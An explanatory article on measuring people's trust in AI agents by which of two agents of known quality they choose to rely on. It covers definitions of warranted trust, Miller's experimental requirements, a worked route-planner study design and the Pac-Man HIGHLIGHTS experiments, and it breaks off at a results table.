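# Measuring trust in AI agents by which of two agents people choose to rely on

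## Trust, reliance and when trust is warranted

Research on trust in automation examines when people hand work over to machines and whether they are right to do so. The field developed around autopilots, process plants and other industrial systems. It now also covers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person, such as planning a route, playing a game or giving advice. Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire, but a smaller number measure it by which agent people choose. In these experiments, a participant gets to know two agents, one of which the experimenter knows to be better, and must then assign each task to one of them without seeing what it will do. The participant's reliance score is the share of tasks given to the better agent.

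People can trust a machine too much or too little, and both cause problems. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. More trust would have helped in the paper mills but made things worse on the ship, so a study that reports only an increase in trust has not yet shown an improvement.

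A driver choosing between two route-planning agents illustrates most of the ideas involved. Agent A's routes get the driver to work on time on 80% of trips, and Agent B's routes do so on 60%. The experimenter knows these figures, but the driver does not.

### Trusting a machine to do something

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. This willingness is based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trusting person, whether or not the trusting person can monitor or control the other party.

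Vulnerability means having something to lose. A driver who lets Agent A choose the route may arrive late, but if being late doesn't matter, the question of trust hardly comes up. Trust also requires more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues point out that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts that boss with bad news. On their account, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on rain but does not trust the weather, because trust must involve another party.

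They had people in mind, and their definition assumes that the other party has a will of its own. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adapt it to machines, arguing that people do attribute intentions to AI. Some philosophers object that one can only rely on a machine, never trust it. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, a person trusts a machine to uphold a particular *contract* if the person believes the machine can uphold it and accepts being vulnerable to what the machine does. A contract is any behaviour that people expect of the machine, whether written down or assumed. The person must also see a risk, meaning an outcome that seems both undesirable and possible.

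Describing trust in terms of contracts requires specifying what a person trusts the agent to do. A driver may trust Agent A to get her to work on time but not trust it at all to keep her location private. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents but fully expects it to crash on long ones, so whether he trusts it depends on the document.

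Context matters in the same way. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, includes it in the definition of trust, so that a person trusts a machine to uphold a contract in a given context. Suppose that half of the driver's trips are on motorways and half are in the city, and that Agent B's 60% is an average of 95% on motorways and 25% in the city. If Agent A is right 80% of the time everywhere, Agent B is the better choice on a motorway, so any claim that one agent is better has to specify the task and the conditions.

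Distrust is believing that the machine will fail to uphold the contract and therefore refusing to be vulnerable to it. It differs from a lack of trust, since someone who has never heard of Agent B neither trusts nor distrusts it.

### Trustworthiness, and trust with the right cause

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent and doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. Jacovi and colleagues call a machine trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of upholding that contract. Mayer and colleagues had earlier divided the trustworthiness of people into ability, benevolence and integrity. A route planner's trustworthiness depends almost entirely on its ability.

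Ability comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold. Let the contract be "on time on at least three trips out of four". Agent A upholds it and Agent B does not. There are then four possible combinations:

| | Agent A (trustworthy) | Agent B (not trustworthy) |
|---|---|---|
| **The driver trusts it** | Warranted trust, if A's ability is the cause | Unwarranted trust |
| **The driver distrusts it** | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust, if B's lack of ability is the cause |

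Miller's simpler version of this table omits the two "if" clauses, though his text makes the same point about causes. The clauses matter because a person can be right by luck. A driver who tosses a coin will pick Agent A half the time, and her choice will then be right even though the facts about the agents played no part in it.

When someone trusts the right agent by luck, the luck is often harder to spot than in a coin toss. Say Ruth trusts Agent A because it has a clean, good-looking map, while Owen trusts it because he tried both agents for a month and counted his late arrivals. Both trust the trustworthy agent, and both will usually get to work on time. Ruth's reason may even seem sound, since companies with large budgets tend to produce both good-looking interfaces and good software, but the interface does not make the predictions any better. Jacovi and colleagues use an example of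 this kind. They also cite 2018 work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

We can tell Ruth from Owen by changing an agent's actual ability and checking whether their trust changes too. If Agent B's planner is put behind Agent A's attractive map and both drivers start again, Ruth will still choose the attractive map and will now be late more often, while Owen will count again and switch to the other agent. This follows Jacovi and colleagues' definition, under which trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the machine's capability could in principle change the trust. They propose testing this by measuring trust, making the machine actually better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

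This test makes warrant a matter of degree, whereas their formal definition is all or nothing. The graded version seems closer to real users, whose trust will usually have several causes. The test also works only if the change comes while people can still notice it. If someone secretly swaps the planners after Owen has finished counting and stopped paying attention, his trust will stay the same for a while, even though it had a good cause. An experiment with two agents of different quality includes the comparison from the start, and Miller lists a deliberate difference in trustworthiness among his requirements for a trust experiment.

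According to Jacovi and colleagues, sociologists treat trust between people as justified, roughly, if the other person did not betray it, because blame between people is hard to assign. Someone who was able and willing to keep a promise may catch a cold and break it. A machine has no intentions of its own and, they argue, its capabilities are well defined, so trust in it can be held to a stricter causal standard. The route planners give another reason to prefer the causal standard. If trust were judged by how each trip turned out, trust in Agent B would be justified 60% of the time.

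Chance can also mislead a careful person. If Owen had tried each agent on only five trips, with each trip independent of the others, he would have had about a 64% chance of seeing Agent A ahead, a 21% chance of seeing a tie and a 14% chance of seeing Agent B ahead. In the last case, he would pick the worse agent even though his trust responded to performance. So a choice, right or wrong, does not prove whether somebody was careful.

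Many papers use the terms "calibrated" or "appropriate" trust instead of warranted trust, though the meanings only partly overlap. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities, and overtrust as trust that exceeds those capabilities. Ruth's trust in Agent A could be well calibrated in this sense, because calibration requires only that match. Lee and See use *resolution* for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A driver who thinks that Agent A is right 99% of the time and Agent B 90% overtrusts both but ranks them correctly. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single accepted definition of appropriate trust and noted that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance.

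### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Reliance is the observable act of letting an agent do a task or settle an answer. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They borrow a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, Owen believes that Agent A has mostly got him to work on time, so he feels confident in it and intends to use it tomorrow. In the morning he switches it on, unless he is running late and has no time to type in the address, in which case he drives without it even though he trusts it as much as before.

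Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which is closer to an intention than to this attitude. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) combine the two definitions in *Trust Us*. In their model, a person weighs how trustworthy the agent seems against the perceived risk, which covers whatever the person expects to gain or lose without the agent. The result is a willingness or unwillingness to use the agent. They too use the example of a navigation system. A driver may say that she trusts it to find the best route in rush hour and then stay on her usual road. Everyone in this dispute distinguishes willingness from action, including Mayer and colleagues, who separate being willing to take a risk from taking it.

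A person can rely on an agent without trusting it when there is no alternative. If Agent B is the only planner that works in a foreign city, a visitor may use it on every trip and expect to be late. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found something similar in interviews with eight graduate students. One of them called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway, saying "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The same students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help, partly for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and they rely on the students' own descriptions of their habits, but they do make it hard to infer trust directly from use.

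People may trust an agent without relying on it, even when neither fear nor shortage stops them. A driver may be sure that Agent A would find a better route and still plan her own because she enjoys maps. Lee and See mention other reasons, such as automation that takes more effort to set up than it saves. People's confidence in their own skill also affects reliance. Lee and See describe a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which system errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident in their own skill, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

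Recent papers still distinguish trust from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), on how people check what language models tell them, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), on choosing among AI advisers, cites earlier findings that people may accept a system's advice despite reservations about the system. Other researchers set trust aside and study whether people rely on the right pieces of advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 such studies, in which appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case. People can do this only if they see the advice. A driver who hands tomorrow's trip to an agent without seeing the route can judge only the agent.

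### Perceived and demonstrated trust

Perceived trust is what a participant reports on a questionnaire or in an interview. One widely copied questionnaire, by Jian and colleagues, has twelve items on topics such as deceit, reliability and integrity. Demonstrated trust is what a participant shows by choosing to rely on an agent when something is at stake. If Owen loses a bonus each time he is late and still lets Agent A handle tomorrow's trip, he has demonstrated some trust in it.

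Confusing trust with reliance can make studies seem to disagree when they may not. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments from 2019 on explanations of AI decisions. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and found that heat maps and examples increased trust, by which they meant the percentage of the machine's predictions that people followed, a measure of reliance. Cheng and colleagues explained a university admissions algorithm to people and found no effect on trust, which they measured with a survey scale. Trust and reliance can differ even within one study. Scharowski and colleagues cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

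Researchers disagree about whether a choice can demonstrate trust. Miller thinks it can, because trust includes accepting vulnerability, and a person who only fills in a form has accepted none. Scharowski and colleagues reply in effect that behaviour measures only reliance, and that researchers who look only at behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust the system. Mayer and colleagues are on their side, since they wanted to measure trust itself with a survey or something like it. Wisniewski and colleagues take the middle position that use is a reliable measure of trust if the experimenter controls the outside factors that also affect use.

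A choice between two agents meets that last condition better than a count of how often people use one. A driver may use an agent because she is short of time or has no other planner, or not use it because she loves maps. If Agents A and B take the same effort to use and differ only in how good they are, none of these reasons explains why she picks A over B.

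## How the two-agent experiment is designed

Researchers often test explanation methods, such as heat maps showing which parts of an image a program used, by asking people how much they trust the program. If people who saw the explanation give higher ratings than people who did not, the researchers usually count the method as a success. Miller objects that this result means little when nobody knows whether the program deserved the trust. A good explanation of a poor program should lower people's trust in it. Suppose an explanation raises drivers' average rating of a route planner from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. If the planner is Agent A, which is on time on 80% of trips, the increase is probably good. If it is Agent B, which is on time on 60%, the drivers may now be late more often.

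Miller's 2022 paper describes an experiment that can distinguish these cases. He took the design from a study of Pac-Man agents by Tobias Huber and colleagues and added a list of requirements for any study of how explanations affect trust.

### What the design requires

Participants must do a task with a measurable outcome, because otherwise nobody can establish which agent is better. Route planning qualifies because each trip is either on time or late, but many real decisions have no such measure. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe varying an AI tool's trustworthiness and measuring reliance as the typical test of appropriate trust, but they argue that it suits only problems with a known right answer and a fixed goal. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which path to take, correctly learns which one is shorter, and then slips in a storm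 because that path has no trees for shelter. The recommendation was accurate, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. This seems a fair objection to using the design for every kind of task. The design still works for route planners and games, but an experimenter would struggle to say which of two agents gives better advice about changing careers.

Participants must also know that they face a risk, which means they will be worse off if they rely on the worse agent or pass over the better one. A study of demonstrated trust must also let participants choose whether to rely on the agent. Both requirements follow from Miller's view that trust includes accepting vulnerability.

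Finally, researchers must deliberately vary the agent's trustworthiness and measure trust at each level. The "trust fall", an earlier behavioural test that David Miller and colleagues proposed in 2016, lacked this step. Participants got to know a machine and then decided whether to rely on its answers or solve the problems themselves. The test measured how much they relied on the machine, but couldn't establish whether that level of reliance was appropriate.

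It is hard to say exactly how many studies meet this last requirement. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on appropriate trust from 2012 to mid-2022. About 40% measured perceived trust, and the most common strategy among these was to change a system's trustworthiness and check whether people's trust ratings rose and fell with it. One study, for example, used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The review gives no figure for all 65 papers. The reviewers also found their papers by searching for terms such as "calibrated trust", so they covered researchers who had a particular reason to care whether trust matched quality. The practice is probably rarer in explanation research generally, which was Miller's target.

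In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. Some participants saw no explanation of the model's estimates, and others saw one of three kinds. One kind, interval counterfactuals, gives ranges of values for a house's features that would have led the model to predict a lower price. In the last part, participants decided for each of 30 houses whether the AI or they themselves should make the estimate, without seeing the AI's figure. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group with no explanation, and the researchers interpret this as greater trust.

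However, everyone in the study worked with the same model. Röber and colleagues write that they met three of Miller's four requirements and would need to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the trust was warranted. The extra reliance may well have helped, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI. But the same explanations might have increased reliance on a bad model just as much. The effect also disappeared for the houses where the researchers hid three of the ten features.

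### Making one agent worse than the other

The easiest way to get two agents of known quality is to take one program and damage a copy of it. Miller suggests adding random noise. Suppose Agent A is on time on 80% of its trips, and Agent B is a copy that gets a bad route on a fraction *q* of its trips. If trips on bad routes are on time only 30% of the time, Agent B is on time on 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* of its trips. Setting this equal to 0.6 gives *q* = 0.4, so the experimenter has to give Agent B a bad route on 40% of its trips.

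If an agent learns by practice, the experimenter can instead train one copy for less time. The experimenter can also give one model less information than the other. Some researchers script the agents' answers instead of using a working program, which is called a Wizard of Oz study. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, scripting gives researchers full control over how often the agent is right but has two drawbacks. The explanations are scripted too, so the results don't show how well any actual explanation method works, and the agent's behaviour may be unrealistic.

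When the study tests an explanation method, it matters where the experimenter adds the noise. Suppose the explanation is a map of the traffic that the planner expects. If the experimenter lets Agent B forecast the traffic properly and then replaces its route with a bad one, the map will look as sensible for Agent B as for Agent A, and it will show a forecast that wasn't used to choose the driver's route. Adding the noise to the forecast avoids this problem because the fault then appears on the map.

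The agents should also differ enough in quality for people to notice, but not so much that everyone picks the better one, because then no explanation could improve their choices. In *Investigating Trust in Interaction with Inconsistent Embodied Virtual Agents*, Moradinezhad and Solovey (2021) tested different levels of helpfulness on eleven students before their main experiment. The students tended to follow an agent completely if it was helpful more than 80% of the time and to ignore it if it was helpful less than 20%. Those limits probably depend on the task, so a new study needs its own pilot.

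### From familiarisation to choice

In the familiarisation phase, each participant watches or uses both agents, with either the explanation method under study or a baseline such as no explanation. Half of the participants start with Agent A and half with Agent B.

In the test phase, the participant picks an agent to do each of a series of new tasks, without seeing either agent's answer or any explanation. The researchers then average the reliance scores within each group. If the explanation method helps people judge the agents, its group should give Agent A more tasks than the baseline group does.

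The experiment ends with a trust questionnaire. Miller keeps it because he would not want an explanation method that gets people to rely on an agent they say they distrust. Participants who have used both agents can also describe how the agents differ, which is useful in an interview.

Hiding the agents' answers determines what people's choices measure, because someone who sees an answer can agree with it without relying on it. Many studies show people an AI's answer and count how often they agree with it, and this was the most common behavioural measure in Mehrotra and colleagues' review. But a person might answer two-option questions correctly 90% of the time without ever looking at the AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the two make their mistakes independently, they will give the same answer on 74% of the questions (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). With an AI that is right 60% of the time,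 they will agree on 58%. A researcher who treated agreement as reliance would wrongly conclude that this person relied on both AIs and sensibly relied more on the better one.

More elaborate measures can have the same problem. Miller discusses one from 2019 by Philipp Schmidt and Felix Biessmann. They calculate how much information a person's answers carry about the AI's answers, then divide that by how much the person's answers carry about the correct answers. A ratio above 1 indicates too much trust and a ratio below 1 too little. If both options are equally common, the person who never looks gets about 0.33 with the better AI and 0.03 with the worse one. Miller notes that this ratio measures agreement, not reliance, and suggests fixing the method by withholding the AI's decision and explanation and asking people to choose between the AI and themselves. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller likewise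 conclude in their 2023 survey of trust calibration studies, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can say about the effects of an intervention.

The experiment also has to leave out the explanation, since it may reveal the answer or show that the agent has misread this task. The participant would then be judging a single answer rather than the agent.

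Miller calls this a within-subject design because each participant meets both agents. The explanation methods usually vary between groups, because someone who has learned from a traffic map that Agent A is better can't forget it before trying the baseline. Showing every method to every person would require a new pair of agents for each method. Miller also describes a between-subject version in which each participant meets one agent and chooses between relying on it and doing the task alone.

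These labels are not very reliable. Röber and colleagues call their experiment within-subjects, although each person saw only one kind of explanation. Moradinezhad and Solovey call theirs between-subjects, although each person met two agents. It is safer to check which agents and explanations each person saw.

### Order and contrast effects

A participant who meets two agents may judge each one partly by the other. Moradinezhad and Solovey tested this with 35 people, mostly students, who answered two sets of 50 general-knowledge questions. Each set came with a different agent, an animated face that reacted when the participant moved the cursor over one of the nine possible answers. A cooperative agent gave its biggest smile and nod to the correct answer on 80% of questions, and an uncooperative agent did so on 20%. Each participant met two cooperative agents, two uncooperative agents, or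 one of each in either order, and afterwards rated their trust in both.

People rated the cooperative agent they met second significantly higher if their first agent had been uncooperative than if it had also been cooperative. The paper's discussion reports a similar effect on ratings of the first agent, but its results don't list that comparison among the significant differences. In at least one clear case, a participant who had decided to work alone because the cooperative agent seemed to be right only about 70% of the time thought much better of that agent after meeting the uncooperative one.

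The order in which people met the agents also affected their ratings. People who met two cooperative agents rated the first 44.3 on average and the second 35.7, on a scale from 10 to 70, although both agents behaved the same way. Ratings of two uncooperative agents showed no such difference.

However, Moradinezhad and Solovey found no sign that the previous agent affected participants' behaviour, which they measured by counting how often participants chose the answer with the biggest smile. Each group had only eight or nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The count can also include answers where participants agreed with the agent without relying on it. A participant who knew every answer and ignored the faces would match the cooperative agent 40 times out of 50 and the uncooperative one 10 times. The actual averages in the first set were 41 and 14. These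 participants did not know every answer, since they got only 52% right with the uncooperative agent, but the count doesn't distinguish answers they knew from answers they took from the agent.

Participants in a two-agent experiment rate Agent A after seeing it next to Agent B, and they might rate it lower if Agent B is better. It therefore makes little sense to compare questionnaire ratings across studies that used different pairs. This should affect the test-phase choices less, because they are already comparisons between the two agents.

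The order in which participants meet the agents can cause a larger error. Suppose participants learn nothing about the agents and give 60% of the tasks to whichever one they met first. If everyone meets Agent A first, the average score is 60%, which looks like good judgement. With counterbalancing, half of the participants score 60% and half score 40%. The average is then the correct 50%, but each individual score is still off by ten points. Counterbalancing works fully only if coming first helps both agents equally. The ratings of the animated faces suggest that it may help a good agent more than a bad one, so researchers should report the results for each order separately.

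### Putting something at stake

Experiments usually have no lasting consequences for participants, so the researcher has to add the risk. Of the 46 user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues examined, 78% included some risk. Participants could win or lose points in 46% of the studies and earn performance bonuses in 22%. Only one study used a task that was dangerous in itself, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling. The reviewers doubt that participants demonstrated trust at all when nothing depended on their choice.

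Miller mainly suggests adding a bonus to the basic payment, for each successful task or for reaching a target. He cites evidence that even small bonuses affect behavior, including a study by Ofra Amir and colleagues in which one-dollar stakes changed decisions in online economic games. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on human-AI decisions with paid online participants and found that 52 mentioned a bonus. The rules varied a lot. One study paid $5 to anyone with accuracy above 65%, another paid $1 if a randomly chosen prediction was correct, and a third added five cents for each correct decision and deducted two for each wrong one. The third rule comes closer to a real risk because participants can lose money they already have.

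It is unclear how much the size of the bonus matters. Kaur and colleagues cite one study in which rewards affected people's overreliance on AI and another in which the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model, at least within the small range it tested. The two studies used tasks too different for a comparison to explain why the results disagree. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular bonus matters would have to vary it.

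Points in a game can also create risk. After one of Miller's experiments, some participants set up a leaderboard, and people started asking to take part again without pay to climb it. Other researchers tie points to money. Röber and colleagues gave each person a starting score of 100 that fell with every error, and a higher score meant a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) measured trust by how many of their 100 points participants sent to an AI system. The points they sent tripled in value, the AI decided how many to return, and participants later exchanged their points for money.

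The third option is to deceive participants into thinking that they are at risk, which Miller considers powerful but ethically problematic. In a mild example from the review by Kaur and colleagues, researchers told participants that at least the top half of them would get a $2 bonus for thorough work, then gave it to everyone. Nobody lost money, but deception also has a practical problem. People who take part in many online studies may learn to doubt what researchers tell them, and participants who don't believe in the stakes don't feel at risk. Since real bonuses are cheap, there is rarely much need for deception in a two-agent experiment.

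Miller warns that choices made for small stakes don't show that an agent is trustworthy enough for a serious decision. Losing a small bonus is very different from undergoing an invasive medical treatment. A driver might let Agent A plan a trip when only 10p is at stake, but still plan her own route to a job interview.

### A complete study on paper

The following study is small enough for one researcher to run online. It tests whether seeing a route planner's traffic forecast helps people choose the better of two planners.

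Both planners work in a simulated city. Agent A forecasts the traffic on each road and picks the fastest route, which gets the driver there on time on 80% of trips. Agent B is the same program, except that on 40% of trips it makes its forecast from another day's traffic data. The researcher adjusts how different that other day is until the driver arrives on time on 30% of those trips, which brings Agent B to 60% overall, and confirms both figures on a few thousand simulated trips. Participants know the planners only as Blue and Orange.

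The researcher recruits 200 adults and assigns them at random to two equal groups. The forecast group sees each route on a map shaded to show the traffic the planner expected. The baseline group sees the same map without shading. Within each group, half of the participants meet Agent A first and half meet Agent B first. Agent A is Blue for half of the people in each order, so each group has four versions with 25 people each.

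If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a standard power calculation gives a group size of about 98 people for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the groups at the 5% significance level. The standard deviation is a guess, and a pilot with 20 or 30 people would show whether it is roughly right.

| Phase | What participants see | What participants do |
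|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The bonus rule, with an example | Answer two questions about the rule |
| Familiarisation: 10 trips with one planner, then 10 with the other | The route, the actual traffic and the arrival time; the forecast group also sees the forecast | Report after each trip whether it was on time |
| Test: 20 new trips | The start, destination, departure time and deadline | Choose Blue or Orange for each trip |
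| Questionnaire | The names of both planners | Rate their trust in each and describe any difference |

During familiarisation, every participant sees Agent A arrive on time on exactly eight trips out of ten and Agent B on exactly six, in random order. Leaving these totals to chance could mislead some participants, just as a run of only five trips could mislead Owen. Moradinezhad and Solovey similarly allowed their cooperative agent no more than two mistakes in the first ten questions. A difference of two late trips is easy to overlook, so the forecast can still help participants. They get no feedback in the test phase, because they would otherwise keep learning about the planners while the researcher was measuring what they had already learned.

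Each participant gets £5 for about 25 minutes, plus a bonus fund that starts at £1. Every test trip that arrives on time adds 10p to the fund, and every late one takes 10p away. The researcher picks test trips on which Agent A is on time 16 times and Agent B 12 times, so someone who always chooses Agent A earns a bonus of £2.20 and someone who always chooses Agent B earns £1.40. This 80p difference is a low stake, and the write-up should give the figure. Payments come to roughly £1,400 before the recruitment platform's fees.

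The researcher writes down the exclusion rules before collecting any data. The study excludes people who twice fail the questions about the bonus, who misreport more than three of the 20 familiarisation trips, or whose connection drops during the test. It keeps people who always choose the same planner, even if it is the worse one, because their choices are part of the result. The researcher replaces each excluded participant with a new recruit in the same version of the study, so the four versions stay equal in size. The researcher also reports the number of exclusions in each group, because uneven exclusions could bias the comparison. If the shaded maps distract people and more of them fail the checks, those who remain in the forecast group may be unusually attentive, and their better scores might have little to do with the forecast.

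The main comparison is between the two groups' average scores. If the forecast group gives Agent A 70% of its trips and the baseline group gives it 60%, seeing the forecast probably helped people tell the planners apart. But the forecast group might instead rate both planners as more trustworthy and still divide its trips as the baseline group does. This would mean the forecast raised trust without helping people choose between the planners. A researcher who used only one planner and a questionnaire would see only the higher ratings and report a success.

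## Choosing which Pac-Man agent should play for you

Miller modelled his protocol on an experiment in which people watched short videos of programs playing Pac-Man and then chose one to play for them. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze, eating pellets for points and avoiding ghosts. Eating one of the few large pellets, called power pills, briefly turns the ghosts blue, and Pac-Man can then eat them for many more points. A skilled player therefore sometimes takes risks that look foolish in a short clip.

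The agents in these experiments learned to play through reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The experimenter decides what earns a reward. This is usually scoring points, but rewarding something else will produce an agent that plays differently.

### The 2018 experiment: three levels of skill

In a forerunner to this experiment, *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) asked whether a short video could help people judge an agent. Watching whole games takes a long time, and a viewer may give up before anything important happens. Sports scouts solve the same problem by cutting together highlights of a player's games, and Amir and Amir wrote a program that does this for agents.

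The researchers trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, so the researchers knew which agent was better in every pair. They then made three kinds of video, each with five clips. One kind showed the moments that their program, HIGHLIGHTS, picked as most important. Another showed the first clips from the agent's play, as if the viewer had started watching and run out of time. The third showed clips drawn at random. None of the videos showed the score.

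Forty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, each compared the three possible pairs of agents using each of the three kinds of video, for nine comparisons in total. In each comparison, they chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf. They earned $1.50 plus 10 cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with the highlights as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

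A second experiment, with 48 new people, replaced the opening clips with highlights chosen to avoid showing similar moments. Ordinary highlights may show five nearly identical escapes. On the hardest pair, the more varied highlights significantly raised the odds of a correct choice, to about four times the odds with ordinary highlights. There was no significant difference on the other two pairs.

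The hardest comparison was between the low- and medium-quality agents, whose average scores were only 470 points apart. The medium- and high-quality agents were 1,094 points apart. The 2021 paper is inconsistent about this when it summarises the earlier study. Its text gives medium against high as the hardest comparison, but a figure caption gives low against medium, which matches the original paper.

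The easiest pair, low against high, produced the strangest result. The opening clips were especially misleading for this pair, which Amir and Amir suspect was because the best agent took more risks early in the game. One participant wrote that this agent "made some risky turns which will end his play" before the other agent's. These participants were judging the agents by their behaviour, as Owen did with his route planners, but the clips showed them an unrepresentative sample of it.

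Highlights can be unrepresentative too. When people chose between the low- and medium-quality agents using the varied highlights, they often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. It led them to the right answer, but ghosts catch good agents as well, and a five-clip video does not show how often. Amir and Amir recognise this problem and suggest that summaries also show how common each situation is.

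People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the first experiment, participants picked the high-quality agent over the medium-quality one significantly more often after watching highlights than after watching random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short video is enough because they don't know what it left out.

One weakness of this design is that every participant judged the same three agents with all three kinds of video. Someone who learned from the highlights that one agent was good at eating ghosts might have recognised its style later in the random clips. The researchers randomised the order of the pairs, which spread any carry-over across the kinds of video but could not prevent it.

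### How the program picks important moments

For each situation in the game, the agent estimates how much reward will follow from each possible move. HIGHLIGHTS uses these estimates, known as action values or Q-values, to identify important moments. In the 2018 version, a moment's importance was the value of the best move minus the value of the worst.

Suppose Pac-Man is at a crossroads with a ghost approaching from below. The estimated values are 120 for left, 115 for up, 110 for right and 20 for down. The 2018 formula gives this moment an importance of 100 because moving down would be a serious mistake.

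The 2021 study instead calculated importance as the best move's value minus the second-best move's value. The crossroads then has an importance of only 5, because Pac-Man has three good ways out. If left were worth 120 and every other move 20, both formulas would give 100. The newer formula therefore gives a high score only when one move is much better than all the others.

The researchers changed the formula because their new version of the game had nine joystick actions instead of four moves. Some of these overlap, since pushing the stick left often has the same effect as pushing it up and left. Two of the three new agents hardly ever used certain actions, so they had learned little about what those actions were worth, and the lowest action value could be almost arbitrary.

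The overlap probably causes a problem for the newer formula too. If going left is the only escape and two joystick actions both go left, the best and second-best values may be nearly equal, and the formula would then rate a life-or-death moment as unimportant. The highlights still improved people's choices in 2021, but these studies measure importance by applying a particular formula to the agent's own estimates. A badly trained agent may have poor estimates, so its highlights may leave out moments a person would want to see.

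The program also picks each agent's highlights separately. A viewer may see one agent escape from a corner and the other eat a power pill, and can't tell how each would have handled the other's situation. Amir and Amir suggested that people comparing two agents might do better with moments when the agents would act differently. *I Don't Think So* (2021) tests such summaries against HIGHLIGHTS, using agents that play the arcade game Frogger.

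### The 2021 experiment: three different goals

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) used three agents that had learned to pursue different goals. Each was a neural network that took screen pixels as input and was trained for 5 million steps.

| Agent | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| Regular | Any increase in the game score |
| Power pill | Eating power pills only |
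| Fear-ghosts | Any increase in the game score, with a penalty of 100 when a ghost ate Pac-Man |

An agent trained to eat power pills is not obviously better or worse than one trained to avoid ghosts, so the researchers ranked the agents by average game score, calculated from 10,000 steps of play by each. In each pair, the agent with the higher average was the correct choice. The paper does not give the averages, so it is hard to tell how difficult the three pairs were to judge.

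The researchers tested two kinds of explanation, separately and together. One was the choice of clips. Some participants saw varied highlights, while others saw clips drawn at random from the agent's play, which the paper calls likelihood-based because common situations are more likely to appear. The researchers used ten different sets of random clips so that one lucky or unlucky draw could not decide the result.

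The other explanation was a saliency map, a green heat map laid over the video to show which parts of the screen the agent used. Combining the two explanations gave four groups: random clips, highlights, random clips with maps, and highlights with maps. Each of the 133 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, saw all three agents but belonged to only one group, so seeing one kind of video could not affect their responses to another, as it could in the 2018 design.

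Participants learned the rules, played Pac-Man themselves and had to pass a quiz. Then they watched a video of each agent on its own, described its strategy and selected up to three objects, such as power pills or ghosts, that seemed most important to it. After this, they made three comparisons, each time seeing the videos of two agents and choosing the one they would like to play on their behalf. They also rated their confidence and explained their choice.

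Participants earned $4 plus 10 cents for each correct answer, so the three comparisons could add at most 30 cents, or 7.5% of the basic payment. In 2018 the nine comparisons could add 60%. Miller accepts small bonuses as a real risk, but this one was small even for such studies.

Huber and colleagues excluded 11 people from the analysis of the comparisons because they had apparently not watched the videos. They counted how often each person paused a video, treating a video played to the end as one pause and a video never started as minus one, and excluded anyone whose total was below six, the number of videos in the task. But participants had already watched each agent's video in the earlier task, so someone who remembered the agents well and chose without watching again would also have been excluded.

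### What people chose

The paper reports some results as the number of correct choices out of three and others as proportions. On a single scale, they are as follows:

| Group | Proportion of choices correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
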